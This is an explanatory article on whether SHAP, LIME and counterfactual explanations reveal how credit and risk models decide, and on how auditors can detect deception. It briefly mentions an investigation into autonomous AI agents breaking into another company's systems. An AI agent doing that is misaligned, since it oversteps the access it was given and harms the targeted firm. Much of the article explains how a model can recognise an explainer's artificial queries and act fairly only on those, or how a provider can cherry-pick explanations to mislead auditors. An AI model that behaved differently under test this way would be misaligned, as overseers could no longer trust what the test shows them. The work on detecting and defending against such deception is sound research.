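# Explanations of AI models made for auditors, and whether they reveal how the models decide

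## What model explanations are and how SHAP and LIME compute them

An explanation of an AI model is any chart, list of reasons, example or text meant to show why the model gave a particular output. Lenders, employers and hospitals want explanations because many of the models they use are black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but the computation in between is too complex to follow. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the financial firms that used AI applied some explanation method to it, and 64% used SHAP, which gives every input a share in the result. Yet 46% of the firms that used AI or planned to said they only partly understood the technology, largely because it came from outside suppliers. Researchers disagree about whether explanations help people find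 a model's errors or mainly show that a firm has met a requirement.

When a bank refuses a loan because a model gave the application a low score, at least four people may ask why, starting with the applicant. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) separates three aims she may have: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change before applying again. Learning that her income counted against her may help her understand the refusal, but it doesn't show what income she would need or give her grounds to contest the decision.

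The bank's validator, who checks models independently of the people who built them, must judge whether the model is sound across all the loans it will score. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). Financial firms in the study wanted to see whether a slight change to an input made the output jump, since a large jump can indicate an unstable model.

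A regulator has to judge whether the bank's lending as a whole is lawful, and loan outcomes alone may not be enough to tell. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Both get the loan, so comparing outcomes would show no difference, even though the model penalised one of them more heavily for debt. Validators and regulators are auditors in a broad sense because they check a model on behalf of other people.

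Finally, developers want to know what to repair. They were the main audience for explanations at the organisations Bhatt and colleagues studied, where engineers used them to debug models and few applicants saw one. For some executives, explainability "simply became a checkbox".

In *Managing explanations*, a Financial Stability Institute paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write that customers mostly need a local explanation, which accounts for one output, while developers, validators and regulators care more about global behaviour, meaning the patterns across all of a model's outputs. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all start from single cases, so an auditor who relies on them has to build a view of the whole model from a selection of its decisions.

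### Attributions and counterfactuals

A bank can avoid much of the difficulty of explaining a model by choosing one simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree whose branches anyone can trace. Post-hoc explanations are computed after the fact for models that were not designed to be readable.

Most post-hoc explanations in use are feature attributions, which give each feature (a model input, such as income) a number for its share in the output. A counterfactual explanation instead states what change to the input would have changed the output. In the example that Wachter and colleagues made standard, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. They hold every other variable constant and prefer the smallest change that produces the better result.

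The "smallest" change is hard to define. An applicant might get the loan with £15,000 more income, two more years in her job, or a smaller loan, and there is no natural way to compare pounds with years. Some changes are useless to her, because she cannot make herself younger, and some are unrealistic, because a large rise in income usually comes with a new job. Wachter and colleagues accept that many counterfactuals exist for each decision and suggest giving the applicant several. Counterfactuals are also limited for an auditor, because the statement about £45,000 can be true without revealing that the same applicant would have got the loan on £30,000 at a different postcode.

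### How SHAP divides up a score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. SHAP applies a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the team members are the features, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's score and the model's average score.

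Let $F$ be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the average score the model gives when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The attribution for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in the score when feature $i$ is added to the features already revealed. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The SHAP value of a feature is therefore the average change in the score when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order.

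Suppose the bank's model uses only income and postcode. The average approval score is 0.60. The average is 0.50 given only income, 0.40 given only postcode, and 0.20 given both.

| Order | Change at income | Change at postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 |
| Postcode, then income | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |
| Average | −0.15 | −0.25 |

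SHAP attributes −0.15 to income and −0.25 to postcode, which add up to −0.40, the whole fall in the score from 0.60 to 0.20. Income alone lowers the score by 0.10, and postcode alone lowers it by 0.20. The remaining 0.10 appears only when the two occur together, and SHAP splits it evenly between them. An attribution is therefore a poor guide to how the score would change if one feature were unknown. With the applicant's income known and her postcode unknown, the score is 0.50, which is 0.30 higher, rather than the 0.25 that the attribution suggests.

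Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature effects, only this division has three properties. The effects add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and the effect assigned to a feature does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. The proof gives SHAP a stronger theoretical basis than competing methods, but it applies only after someone has decided how to calculate $v$.

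That decision matters because most models cannot score an application with blanks in it. Lundberg and Lee define $v$ as a conditional average, so the value for "postcode only" is the average score of applicants who share that postcode. Such averages are hard to estimate, so a common shortcut is to treat the features as independent and fill the blanks with values from other people's records, known as the background data.

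The two versions can disagree on points that matter to an auditor. Suppose a model never uses postcode, but people at the applicant's postcode earn less than the town's average. The conditional average for "postcode only" then drops below 0.60, and SHAP attributes part of the refusal to postcode. Under the shortcut, postcode gets zero. Both results are correct, because the first reflects what a postcode reveals and the second reflects what the model does with it. A reader who sees only the chart cannot tell which one it shows.

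The loan example is just as sensitive. If the shortcut gave 0.50 for postcode alone, where the conditional average gave 0.40, and the other three scores stayed the same, income and postcode would get −0.20 each. Postcode would no longer be the leading reason. The sum would still be −0.40, so checking the addition would not reveal the change.

Exact calculation is also impractical for most models. Thirty features have more than a billion possible combinations, so the software scores a sample of them and usually samples the background data as well. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a refused applicant in a German credit dataset. When the researchers kept the model and the applicant fixed and changed only the explainer's settings, the top three reasons changed completely.

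### How LIME fits a simple model

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) was published a year before SHAP. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, based it on the idea that a model too complex to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near a single case. For the refused loan, LIME works as follows.

1. Make a large number of altered copies of the application, changing some of its features at random.
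2. Run the model on every copy and record the score.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the real application, so that near copies count for more.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted scores, usually a linear one with a handful of features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises $\sum \pi(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2$ over the altered copies $z$. Here $f$ is the bank's model, and the weight $\pi(z) = \exp(-D(z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the real application grows. LIME limits the number of features in $g$ to keep it readable. It alters text by deleting words and photographs by greying out patches. Some behaviour can't be explained this way. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no selection of patches can explain.

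The user has to choose the distance measure, the width $\sigma$, the number of copies and the cap. The loan example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose the model gives 0.20 to the real application, 0.50 to a copy with the postcode altered, 0.40 to one with the income altered and 0.60 to one with both altered. If all four count equally, the best linear fit gives −0.15 to income and −0.25 to postcode, the same as SHAP. If the copy with both features altered is too distant to count, the fit passes through the other three scores and gives −0.20 to income and −0.30 to postcode. Lundberg and Lee derived the general weighting that makes LIME's regression return Shapley values, and used it in a version of their tool called Kernel SHAP. LIME's usual weights are rules of thumb and do not have that effect.

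Both methods depend on the model's output for applicants who do not exist. A copy may combine a pensioner's age with a student's job history, or a high salary with a postcode where nobody earns that much. The model may have seen nothing like it in training, and the bank will never have to decide on it. Slack (2022) points out in *Post Hoc Explanations For ML* that a dishonest company can exploit this with a model that detects the artificial copies and treats only those fairly. Bank of England staff found in a simulation that explanations can also go wrong without any tampering.

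### Faithful, plausible, useful

People who call an explanation good may mean that it is faithful (it correctly describes what drove the model's output), that it is plausible (people find it convincing), or that it helps someone find an error. Evidence that an explanation has one of these qualities is weak evidence that it has the others.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often conflate faithfulness with plausibility. They worried about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. Asking the judge whether the account looks right would not help, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats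 pursuing plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical problem.

Jacovi and Goldberg cite Lundberg and Lee among those who confuse plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) with faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). In one of Lundberg and Lee's user studies, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with fever or cough alone but 2 for a patient with both, and participants divided the score between the symptoms. SHAP matched their answers much better than rival methods did. This has some bearing on faithfulness because the participants knew the rule. But the rule fits in a sentence, and nobody can run the same check on a credit model with hundreds of inputs.

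Ribeiro and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly. They trained models that used at most ten features for any case, so they knew which features mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. The result is encouraging, but these models were simple enough to interpret with little need for a tool like LIME.

An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model works.

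The best-known early test of whether explanations help people find a model's errors is also by Ribeiro and colleagues. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using twenty photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Graduate students with some training in machine learning saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with the image patches LIME highlighted. The number of students who trusted the model fell from 10 of 27 to 3, and the number who named snow as a likely cue rose from 12 to 25.

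That is a large effect, but the conditions favored it. Anyone who looked at the highlighted patch could see the flaw. The students were also looking at the same pictures for a second time, which may explain part of the effect, since no group looked twice without explanations. No one saw a sound model, so the experiment could not show whether explanations also cause false alarms. Most importantly, the people who supplied the explanations wanted the students to find the flaw.

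### Cooperative and adversarial settings

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, base their argument on whether the party giving an explanation and the party receiving it want the same thing. In a cooperative setting they do. Debugging is the clearest case, and a firm developing a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it comes close. In an adversarial setting their interests conflict. A bank that refuses a loan knows the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation she cannot contest.

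The bank can get an explanation that suits it without lying. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to the same prediction of the same model, and the methods disagreed about which features had mattered most. They argue that a complicated model contains no unique true reason for its prediction that could settle such disagreements. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem does not contradict this, because it applies only once the bank has chosen the value function $v$ and the three properties the explanation must satisfy.

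Wachter and colleagues were more hopeful. They expected counterfactuals to reconcile the interests of the two sides, since a bank can use one to give an applicant something to act on without disclosing how its model works. That seems right for an applicant who wants to reapply, but it is much less convincing for one who suspects discrimination, because the bank chooses which counterfactual to give.

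Bordt and colleagues observe that people have a reason to explain honestly when the listener will come back and check, but that a refused applicant usually asks only once. A regulator does come back, which might restrain the bank, but only if the regulator can check the bank's explanations. Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner with enough access to test an explanation can usually test the model's decisions directly, and then hardly needs the explanation. Their argument is strong when the examiner already knows what to test for, but weaker when nobody has thought of the problem yet, such as an image classifier relying on snow in the background.

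## A biased classifier that LIME and SHAP showed as harmless

A model can decide on race alone and still get harmless-looking explanations from both LIME and SHAP. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* for an imaginary firm that wants to use a biased model for decisions such as bail, parole or credit. Customers and regulators can send the model any input and see its output, and they run one of the two tools before they approve it. The firm wants to pass this check without removing the bias. Researchers use the term "fairwashing" for presenting a biased model as fair through misleading explanations.

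### What the two tools reported

The researchers used three public datasets. COMPAS contains criminal histories and reoffending risk scores for 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, of whom 51.4% are African-American. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 American communities, including the share of residents who are white. German credit covers about 1,000 loan applicants, 69% of them men.

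For each dataset, the researchers wrote a deliberately crude rule. On COMPAS, it labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. On German credit, it used only gender. They then built classifiers that applied the biased rule to realistic records but used harmless decoy features on the artificial records that LIME and SHAP generate. For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the decoys were one or two meaningless columns they had added. For German credit, the decoy was the loan rate as a percentage of income.

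The table gives the share of test cases in which race or gender lost first place in the explanation.

| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | not tested |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME originally gave race a weight of −0.42 and the decoy zero. After the change, LIME gave race zero and the decoy 0.42, although race still decided the case.

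SHAP was harder to fool with two decoys. Its values must add up to a fixed total, and SHAP tends to spread that total over several features when no single one stands out. In this test, race still ranked as the most important feature in a third of the COMPAS cases. According to the paper's introduction, neither tool flagged the sensitive feature as important in any test case, but these figures contradict that.

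The classifiers built to deceive SHAP did not always follow the firm's biased rule. They agreed with it on 91% of test records for COMPAS, 80% for German credit and 75% for Communities and Crime, presumably because they misclassified some real records as artificial. The classifiers built to deceive LIME agreed with the rule on every test record.

The firm also has to guess which tool the auditor will use. Classifiers designed to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, and those designed for SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing the expected tool's settings did not help the auditor, since the deception worked equally well across a range of LIME widths and with different amounts of SHAP background data. An auditor therefore gains more from running a second tool than from retuning the first. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and found combinations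 of LIME and SHAP that revealed the bias substantially better than the original methods.

### Why artificial records leave room for deception

The deception is possible because a model can treat the altered copies differently from real people. Two models can match on every real defendant and differ only on records that no real defendant has, and the tools may still explain them quite differently.

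The copies are often easy to recognise. When Slack and colleagues plotted COMPAS records with LIME's altered copies, the two groups fell in visibly different regions. In their experiment, LIME added random noise to every value, which can produce a defendant with a negative number of previous offences. SHAP's copies take their values from the background data and are harder to tell from real records.

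The deception works better the more reliably the classifier separates the two kinds of record. Slack and colleagues measured this reliability with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. LIME's explanations were very vulnerable once the score passed 0.8. SHAP's began to shift at about 0.45, but only gradually, and hiding race completely required very accurate separation.

One response is to make the copies more realistic. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, instead looked for signs that a model was treating an explainer's queries differently from other inputs. They had some reservations about the redesigned tools. A version of SHAP that compares each person only with similar people resists the deception, but nobody has established whether it keeps the properties that make SHAP appealing. A constrained version of LIME also resists it, but experts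 have to write the constraints by hand.

### Comparing answers to an explainer with answers about real people

Carmichael and Scheirer assume an auditor who can send queries but sees only the final decision, "approve" or "refuse", without a score. She doesn't know what type of model she is testing, but she has her own collection of realistic records. Their test, CAD-Detect, looks for decisions that are odd given the decisions on similar real cases.

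1. The auditor sends most of her realistic records to the model and notes the decisions, which serve as the picture of normal behaviour.
2. She sends the remaining real records, followed by the altered copies that LIME or SHAP makes from them.
3. For each of these queries, she finds the 15 closest records from step 1 and checks whether the model decided them the same way.
4. She compares how normal the decisions look on real records with how normal they look on altered copies.

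The score in step 3 is

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}},$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance to the furthest of the 15 neighbours that got the same decision as the query, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to the furthest that got the opposite one. Suppose the model refuses an application, and these distances are 2 for refused neighbours and 3 for approved ones. The refusal scores 3/5, or 0.6. An approval would have scored 0.4. If the model had refused all 15 neighbours, an approval would score zero, since the method then treats $d_{\text{same}}$ as infinite.

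Step 4 compares the two distributions of scores by the areas under their cumulative curves. Over the full range from 0 to 1, the difference between these areas equals the average score on real records minus the average score on altered copies. A large positive difference suggests that the model applies a different rule to an explainer's queries than to real records.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested CAD-Detect on the three datasets that Slack and colleagues had used, with and without the deception. The table gives separate results for one and two decoys where they differ.

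| Dataset | LIME, no deception | LIME, deception | SHAP, no deception | SHAP, deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 and 0.25 |
| German credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 and 0.13 |

They report that the test caught every deception without a false alarm. The result is convincing for SHAP, because any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separates the deceptive models from the others. For LIME, the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, and the scores on either side of that gap had a standard deviation of about 0.01 over ten repetitions, which is as wide as the gap. A LIME-based test with one fixed threshold could therefore easily give the wrong result in a single audit. An auditor with a new dataset would also have to set the threshold without knowing how a non-deceptive model would score.

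LIME's copies are so unlike real records that a classifier's ordinary behaviour on them looks odd, so LIME's scores are high even without deception. This mismatch with real records makes LIME easy to fool and also makes the deception harder to detect.

A companion method, CAD-Defend, tries to recover the true explanation. It discards the altered copies on which the model's decision looks abnormal, generates new ones until it has enough, and runs LIME or SHAP on the resulting set. On COMPAS, race reappeared as a leading reason. The one partial failure was LIME on Communities and Crime with a single decoy, where the racial feature ranked second more often but did not rank first more often. CAD-Detect still flagged that model. CAD-Defend's explanations during a deception were very close to those the tools produced when there was none.

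The method did not need much data on COMPAS. Using a tenth of the records for step 1 hardly reduced accuracy, and the detection score became steady after about 1,000 altered copies. But realistic records can be expensive or hard to collect, and a burst of strange queries may alert the firm, so Carmichael and Scheirer advise auditors to spread the queries out. They did not test a firm that deceives only occasionally, and other research suggests such a firm is hard to catch. A positive result does not necessarily mean the firm is deceiving auditors, because it may treat unusual queries differently to protect privacy or to stop competitors from copying its model.

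### Scoring an explanation without knowing the right answer

Sometimes an auditor already has an explanation, perhaps from the firm, and has to decide whether to believe it. Researchers have developed scores for judging explanations, but many have the same weakness as LIME and SHAP. One common measure, PGI, alters the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the model's output moves. Its counterpart, PGU, alters the lowest-ranked features, which should move the output little if the explanation is accurate. Both depend on the model's behaviour on artificial records, so a model that produces misleading LIME explanations can produce misleading scores too.

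*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a score called AXE that uses only real records. It assumes that if a feature matters, knowing it should help someone predict the model's decision. To score the explanation of a refusal, AXE takes only the features that the explanation ranks highest. It finds the real applicants most similar to the refused one on those features, and predicts the decision from what the model decided for them. The score for a dataset is the proportion of predictions that match the model's decisions.

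Suppose a model approves or refuses loans by postcode alone, and approves about half of all applicants. If an explanation gives income as the main reason, AXE predicts the model's decision on an applicant from its decisions on others with similar incomes. They live at many postcodes, and some were approved while others were refused, so the prediction is little better than chance. If the explanation gives postcode as the main reason, AXE uses applicants with the same postcode, who all got the same decision, so the prediction is correct.

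In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, a workshop paper from January 2026, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues present AXE as a way to tell apart models that make similar predictions by different means. The paper's main test uses ten manipulated classifiers of the kind Slack and colleagues had built. For each classifier, the researchers wrote truthful explanations, which named race or gender as the most important feature, and false ones, which named a decoy. AXE scored the truthful explanations between 0.955 and 1.000 and the false ones between 0.680 and 0.765, so it rated the truthful explanations better for all ten classifiers. PGI failed to do so for three classifiers and PGU for seven. In a separate comparison reported in the 2025 paper, PGI and PGU also gave good scores to randomly generated explanations.

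The perfect record is partly due to how the test was set up. Race or gender decided every real case, so it predicted the decisions almost perfectly. If a lender's model gave race a small weight among a hundred other inputs, the difference in scores could be slight. The researchers also supplied the truthful explanation themselves. In practice, LIME and SHAP might both fail to produce it, and the auditor would have to think of testing race. She could not detect the problem from a single score, because explanations that named a decoy still scored about 0.7.

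AXE also measures what predicts a decision, which can differ from what the model uses. Like SHAP's conditional averages, it can treat postcode as important in a model that uses only income. AXE is therefore more useful for finding proxies than for proving how a model works.

An auditor with the data for this test could have caught these classifiers without any explanation. She would have real records, the model's decisions and each person's race. On COMPAS, counting the decisions by race would have shown that the model labelled every African-American defendant, and nobody else, high-risk. This supports the argument by Bordt and colleagues that an examiner with enough access can test the decisions directly. AXE adds most when the auditor would not have thought to check the suspicious feature.

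### How much access an auditor needs

CAD-Detect and AXE both assume that the model's answers about realistic records are true. A firm that recognises the auditor, as well as the artificial records, could answer all her queries fairly while still discriminating against its customers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) reports that outside auditors often have no access to the model, its training data, code or documentation.

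In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much auditors gain from additional access. In their experiment, a developer sometimes replaced the model's answer about one person with its answer about a similar person who had received the opposite decision. To detect these false answers, they trained a detector on about 1,050 small classifiers and tested it on others. The detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

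Given only the model's decisions, the detector scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Also giving it the model's raw scores raised the average by 0.08. Access to the network layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The resulting score of about 0.69 is much too low to rule out deception. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

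This seems to conflict with Carmichael and Scheirer, who detected deception from the model's decisions alone. But their auditor could compare many truthful answers about real people with false ones, which were all given in response to artificial records. The detector that Goyal and colleagues built had to classify one answer at a time from an unfamiliar model, and the developer had picked each false answer to look plausible. Queries can therefore be enough if the auditor has a trustworthy set of decisions for comparison, but she needs to see inside the model if any answer may be false.

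The need for access also depends on the question. When Goyal and colleagues estimated the difference in approval rates between two groups from a model's truthful answers, deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's own model was large enough to use them. Both experiments used small models with five inputs and synthetic data, so the figures are a poor guide to a real credit model. The contrast between the two tasks is more likely to hold for one.

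It is harder to tell whether access to the training data would help an auditor, because Goyal and colleagues did not test it. The data would give her plenty of realistic records, but Carmichael and Scheirer's method works with records she collects elsewhere. It also can't show which rule produced a particular answer. Access to the code and the model would help more directly, since a program that switches between two rules has to contain both. Popoola and Sheppard cite a 2022 proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see a model's predictions, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model.

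Inspection still leaves the question of whether the firm goes on using the model it showed. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a firm could change after an audit without contradicting it. The auditor checks $B$ records, and the firm must keep its decisions on those but may alter any others. They prove that the difference in approval rates between two groups can then grow by at least

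$$\max\left\{\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},\,0\right\},$$

where $N$ is the number of people whose decisions the firm could reverse to widen the difference, and $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and the audited model approves 600 men and 500 women. The firm could widen the difference by approving the 400 refused men and refusing the 500 approved women, so $N$ is 900. If the auditor checks 300 of these applications, chosen as well as possible, the firm can still change the other 600 decisions and raise the difference from 10 percentage points to 70. She would have to check all 900 applications to prevent any increase.

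This is a worst case because it assumes a model flexible enough to treat each unchecked applicant however the firm likes. When Verma and colleagues tried ordinary models, the firm had much less room for manipulation. With logistic regression, a simple and widely used model, checking about 50 COMPAS records left little room. Neural networks are more flexible. Verma and colleagues suggest repeated audits and monitoring after deployment, which their single-audit calculation leaves out.

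*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists several ways to audit a model without full access: checking its answers against what the auditor already knows, comparing them with a second trusted source, and hiding the audit records among many others so that the firm cannot single them out. Cryptographic proofs can replace queries altogether, but a proof that a fairness figure was computed correctly does not show that the inputs were the model's real answers.

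To rule out this kind of deception, an auditor would need to inspect the model and see decisions about real people that the firm could not select or edit. Few outside investigators get that much access. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation into how OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into another company's systems. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

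### Whether any company has done this

None of these papers documents a real lender or employer that hid a biased model from an explanation tool. Slack and colleagues imagined their firm, Carmichael and Scheirer invented one called ACME, and the experiments by Rawal, Goyal and Verma and their colleagues are simulations.

This kind of deception is probably rare. The firm would have to build it on purpose, and the code would be damning evidence in court. The firm would also have to guess which tool the auditor would use, and if that tool was SHAP, it might have to give up some of the bias it was trying to protect. Anyone able to count the results in its lending or hiring records could still find that they were unequal.

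But the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because an auditor who relied on LIME would have seen nothing wrong with the COMPAS classifier, and few auditors have the access to look further. Companies in other industries have cheated tests in this way. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

The objection does affect where auditors should spend their effort. A validator inside a bank has little reason to search every model for a hidden second rule. But a regulator who accepts SHAP charts as proof that a lender ignores race could be misled, because the experiments show that SHAP can produce such charts for a model that decides on race alone. A firm may also be able to get a flattering chart without tampering with its model, since it can often choose among several valid explanations.

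## Choosing the most favourable of several valid explanations

A bank's model rejects an application from a woman who earns £30,000 and has spent two years in her job. It would have approved her if she had earned £45,000, if she had earned £38,000 and spent four years in the job, or if only her postcode had been different. All three counterfactual explanations are true, and the bank needs to send her only one. She will probably look for a better-paid job if she receives the first, but the third may lead her to ask a lawyer whether the bank uses postcodes as a substitute for race.

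The bank can defend choosing the first explanation because it gives her something to work towards. For the same reason, a bank might leave out every explanation that involves sex or age, but she might need one of those to contest the decision.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines when choosing among valid explanations is improper. The provider's full procedure consists of the models, the methods that generate counterfactuals, and a rule for ranking the results and breaking ties. The models and methods produce a set of candidate explanations for each applicant. The provider has cherry-picked if it reports any candidate other than the one ranked first.

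In one example, a model rejects a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 on a temporary contract. Two of the five candidate explanations are enough to show the problem.

| Change that would have led to approval | Features changed | Distance from her application |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, and male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, permanent contract, and aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The distance counts a change of gender or contract as 1 and scales income and age from 0 to 1 across the candidates. A rule to change as few features as possible selects the first explanation, which reveals that gender matters, while a rule to minimise distance selects the second. A provider can therefore look at the candidates, pick the one it likes, and then announce the rule that selects it. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance", meaning that the provider's stated procedure leaves out the rules, methods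 or runs it tried and rejected.

This definition of cherry-picking assumes that the procedure for choosing explanations is sound and that the provider fixed it before seeing any results. A bank that openly excludes gender from its explanations would not be cherry-picking, because it would always report the explanation its procedure ranks highest. But the applicant would still not learn whether gender affected the decision. Someone other than the bank has to judge whether that exclusion is acceptable.

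### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues tested whether this kind of selection can be detected, using Adult, a set of US census records often used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They generated counterfactuals with DiCE, a program that swaps in values from other people's records at random until the prediction changes. The result depends on the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices, so they used ten seeds to get ten candidates for each person. An imaginary provider secretly avoided any candidate that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

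An auditor with full access has the code, the model, the seeds and the stated ranking rule. When the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactual, the auditor could rerun the procedure and find cases where a closer one existed. When the provider claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, the explanations for the first ten people showed nothing wrong, because a harmless candidate always tied for the fewest changes. The manipulation was detectable in eight of the first 100 people's explanations. At that rate, a random sample of ten would miss it about two times in five.

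With partial access, the auditor may have the code but not the seeds, so she has to look for signs of cherry-picking in the explanations themselves. Secretly avoiding sensitive features does not always make explanations longer. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each pair using the same seeds with and without this restriction, and averaged the results over 500 people. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features. DiCE stops at the first change that works, so a narrower search can find a short explanation sooner. Changing the seed often affected the usual quality scores more than cherry-picking did.

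Selective explanation is hardest to detect for people who have only the explanations, such as refused applicants who compare their letters. If the bank has disclosed nothing about its model or explanation method, any explanation it sent could have come from some combination of the two. But if the bank claims to use a very simple model, the letters can contradict that claim. For example, a plain linear scorecard adds up points, so a higher income must move everyone's score in the same direction. If the letters show that earning more would help women and hurt men, the bank's claim is false.

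### Running SHAP until the chart looks right

Feature attributions give the provider a similar choice. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times for each person on the same model, changing the seed that selected 100 background records. Their datasets included Give Me Some Credit, with 45,000 borrowers, and German credit, with 988 applicants. The table gives their results for one type of neural network.

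| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different leading features | People whose leading feature changed at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 67.7% |
| German credit | 4.4% | 8.1% |

A lender that ran the tool five times could therefore have chosen between different leading reasons for two thirds of the people in the first dataset, but for only one in twelve people in the second. Of the five model types tested with ordinary random sampling, this network had the least stable top three reasons, so a lender using another model would usually have less choice.

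The German applicant whose top three reasons changed completely was also unusual in that no feature appeared in her top three in more than three of the five runs. The median applicant had three features that appeared there in at least four. The model was 94% confident that she was a bad risk, so a confident prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation.

The attributions moved very little between runs, but when several features have nearly equal attributions, a small shift can change their order. Rerunning SHAP therefore lets a lender choose among factors of similar weight, but it would probably not hide a factor that dominates the decision. Using more background data reduces the choice. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top three features fell from 49% with 100 background records to 19% with 1,600.

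### A simple stand-in for a complex model

A provider can also train a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate the complex one, and present it as an explanation of how the complex model decides. LIME fits a surrogate around a single case, while a global surrogate is meant to cover every case. Auditors usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of cases on which it agrees with the original model, but a provider can still use a high-fidelity surrogate to deceive them.

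Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, imagine a regulator who asks a bank for a surrogate decision tree. The regulator limits the number of levels to keep the tree readable and lets the bank choose the sample of cases. Wilhelm and Zweig make the bank's customers elves and ogres to avoid arguments about real groups. The bank's model approves elves who earn more than ten coins and refuses all ogres.

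The standard algorithm for building such a tree starts with the question that best separates approvals from refusals. It measures how mixed a group is by the Gini index,

$$1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2,$$

where $p$ is the share approved. The index is 0 if everyone got the same decision and 0.5 if the group is evenly split. For each question, the algorithm averages the index over the resulting groups, weighted by size, and picks the question with the lowest average.

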